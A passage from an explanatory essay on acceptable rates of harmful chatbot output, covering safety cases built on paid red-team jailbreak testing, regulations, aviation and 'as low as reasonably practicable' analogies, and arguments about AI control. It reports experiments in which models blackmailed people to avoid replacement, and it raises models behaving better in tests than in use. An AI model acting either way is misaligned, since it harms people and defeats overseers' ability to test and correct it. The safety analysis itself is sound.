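The result is uncertain because most of the inputs are estimates, many from surveys of experts. If each of the four factors in the simple formula could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the result will more typically be off by a factor of about nine. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

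Risks with the same average loss can also differ in ways people care about. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean losing about that much every year, or a 1% chance each year of losing $100 billion. A society might reasonably pay much more to avoid the second, especially if it couldn't recover from the loss.

### Arguing that the risk is low enough

A safety case ties these measurements to a decision. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK AI Security Institute says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two.

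The safety argument for a weak model can be short, because the model can't do serious harm. If a model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence on whether they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking after release, and justifies its conclusion. The order matters because a developer that tests first and sets the requirement afterwards can call almost any result good enough.

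Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, wrote an example of such a case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the chatbot doesn't increase a certain kind of risk above a threshold T. To support the claim, the developer hires people to attack the safeguards and records how many harmful requests they fulfil as they spend more time. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). The attackers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and the developer pays them large sums when they succeed.

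Banning the attackers' accounts would slow the test, so the developer lets the attackers continue and adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures that delay by trying to open new accounts after a ban. The developer enters all these times into the model of expected harm and releases the chatbot only if the result is below T.

After the release, the attackers keep looking for jailbreaks, and also search social media and black markets for ones that other people have found. If the estimated risk is rising toward T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with invented figures, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross T, because harmful projects take time, so a one-month response was fast enough.

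This developer expects jailbreaks and promises to act before they raise the risk too far, which it may be able to do. But the plan works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long if a jailbreak would let someone cause a disaster within days, and they leave such cases as an open problem. Their method is also harder to apply where many routes lead to the same harm, as in cybersecurity, because the test requests may miss the route an attacker takes.

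A safety case can also look more certain than it is. At the lowest level of detail, the example contains eleven claims, among them that the test requests are representative and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eleven were true would be

0.95¹¹ ≈ 57%

One false claim wouldn't necessarily put the risk above T, because the developer is supposed to leave a margin at each step. But if the margins are too generous, the case will produce repeated false alarms.

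Companies have adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about the dangers of misaligned models as numbered claims, several of them about expected harm. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their biological safeguards, but not a full, valid safety case. Nobody can tell whether a safety argument has succeeded without a threshold, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, as well as truly independent audits.

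### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover the most advanced models, and none sets a maximum rate of harmful output.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous abilities. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be.

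The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it define their own risk tiers, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Their safeguards must also be robust enough against deliberate attempts to get around them, including jailbreaks, but the code doesn't set a numerical threshold for robustness.

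These rules are closest to the safety-case approach, except that the company chooses the threshold. A developer can comply with all three even if people jailbreak its models, as long as it follows its own framework. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for such a framework, based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

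*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would answer the complaint about companies setting their own standards by giving that job to federal agencies. The agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. However, the proposal would not set a failure rate.

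### Lessons from aircraft and factories

Aviation has numerical targets that depend on the severity of a failure. Under American and European guidance for certifying large aircraft, a system failure with major effects should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for hazardous failures and about once in a billion hours for catastrophic ones, which would usually destroy the aircraft.

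Regulators derived the last figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Assuming that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, they divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A chatbot developer could copy the method by deciding how much harm of each kind is tolerable and calculating the failure rate that would keep harm within that limit. This would suit failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a bad reply to someone in distress. The developer could estimate how often these failures occur from a large sample of conversations, and the estimate would probably still apply next month.

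The method doesn't work when there is an attacker. A chatbot's failure rate against determined users could be one in a billion on Monday and close to 100% on Tuesday if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak overnight, whereas a valve doesn't become more likely to fail because someone has published a study of it. Engineers can also multiply the failure rates of two independent pumps to get the chance that both fail, but they can't do the same for two chatbot safeguards, because an attacker looks for one input that defeats both. The aviation guidance excludes sabotage from the outside events it covers, and airlines and governments deal with it in other ways, such as luggage screening and locked cockpit doors.

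The British rule of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" works better when there are attackers. Under this rule, an employer has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and prevents $2 million of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the British rule might require it, because $3 million isn't grossly disproportionate to $2 million. For members of the public, the regulator also treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

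The rule's requirements change as attacks and defences change. When Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers need by more than 95%, it became much harder for any developer to argue that classifiers were too expensive. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards also lists the attacks that a leading model should withstand using only defences that other developers already run, so a company that falls short can't claim that those defences are impractical.

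The rule is still open to dispute because a developer has to estimate the harm before comparing it with the drawbacks of preventing it. Those drawbacks should include wrongly blocked requests, and companies and security researchers may disagree about how much these matter.

### Do the failures show a lack of control?

In December 2022, Scott Alexander argued from ChatGPT's failures that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their own systems. OpenAI had tried hard to stop the chatbot from producing certain kinds of output, but users got it to produce them anyway. A rate of occasional failure that might be tolerable in a chatbot would not be tolerable in a far more capable system.

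If a very capable system took ten million important actions a day and one in a billion were catastrophic, it would cause a catastrophe about every hundred days. Even a rate a thousand times lower would be far too high if humanity couldn't recover from the first catastrophe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, still makes a version of this argument. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists jailbreaks among the early signs that AI is hard to control, and says that "with just a few words" people can jailbreak every AI to date. The UK AI Security Institute's results support the claim that every AI can be jailbroken, at least for the systems it has tested. But the claim that a few words are enough is out of date for the best-defended subjects, where experts have needed hours and FAR.AI's toolkit found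 no jailbreaks.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied to Alexander that OpenAI could have avoided the unwanted content by leaving it out of the training data, but preferred to train on the whole internet and clean up the output afterwards because that was easier. The filtering experiments support the claim that leaving content out works for rare technical knowledge, but not for offensive remarks, so the reply answers only part of Alexander's argument.

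More fundamentally, resisting misuse and having good aims are different properties. An honest locksmith might be fooled into opening a stranger's front door for a burglar. A spy inside a company has bad aims but might follow every security rule until the day it matters. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining something dangerous, this shows that the chatbot can be fooled, like the locksmith, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot wants to cause harm.

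The distinction also means that a very low rate of harmful outputs wouldn't prove that a model has good aims. MIRI also cites experiments in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. No user had asked for this, so a test of refusals wouldn't have detected it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats misalignment as a separate danger, with its own evidence.

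Part of Alexander's argument still holds despite the distinction, because it was about control as much as aims. Developers use similar training methods to teach a model to refuse and to give it good values. Some models trained to refuse have looked nearly perfect in ordinary tests, even though much of the change affected only the first few words of a reply. The same could happen with values, so a developer might see good behaviour in every test and still not know how deep it went. However, a jailbreak usually takes someone searching for a weakness, and a model with roughly good values might behave well as long as nobody is trying to corrupt it.

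AI Lab Watch considers preventing misuse much easier than preventing misalignment, so it finds the companies' current performance on misuse worrying. It treats their record on the easier problem as evidence about how they will handle the harder one, without assuming that a jailbroken model has bad aims. That is reasonable, though the record is uneven. By FAR.AI's measure, the best-protected models cost at least 240 times as much to break as the worst-protected, so some of the weakness comes from companies that haven't used the defences already available.

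The two problems are also connected in the safety case, because Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the model isn't pretending to be safer during tests than it will be in use. They think this is reasonable for the models they have in mind. If a future model could reliably deceive its testers, a developer could no longer trust even its measured rate of harmful output.

### Zero as an aim and as a condition

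Zero can be a good aim even if nobody expects to reach it. In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted "Vision Zero", the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The government kept the roads open and treated each death as a sign that something needed fixing. A chatbot developer with the same attitude would keep fixing jailbreaks even after its rate of harmful outputs was low.

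If a model could be released only when testing found no harmful outputs, a developer could meet the requirement by testing less. Suppose one attack in 10,000 succeeds against a model. A developer that tries 1,000 attacks has a 90% chance of finding no failures and being allowed to release the model, while one that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find some and have to hold it back.

Perhaps no general-purpose chatbot can meet the condition, either. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The newsletter concludes that anyone who sells a jailbreak-proof model "is selling something that cannot exist". That is probably true of general-purpose chatbots, but the proof, like the other impossibility results, doesn't show how rare failures could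 become.

Even the order against Fable 5 may not have been a demand for zero harmful outputs. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also links the order to Anthropic's slow response.

For the worst harms, a regulator could set a strict condition that can be checked, such as requiring independent experts to spend 500 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and find none. A developer that failed would have to improve its safeguards, restrict access or remove the model's ability to help with such weapons. The same test would be far too expensive for insults, and too weak for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it failed. If a developer can't show that such a failure is rare enough, the only safe way to meet a condition of zero is not to release the system.
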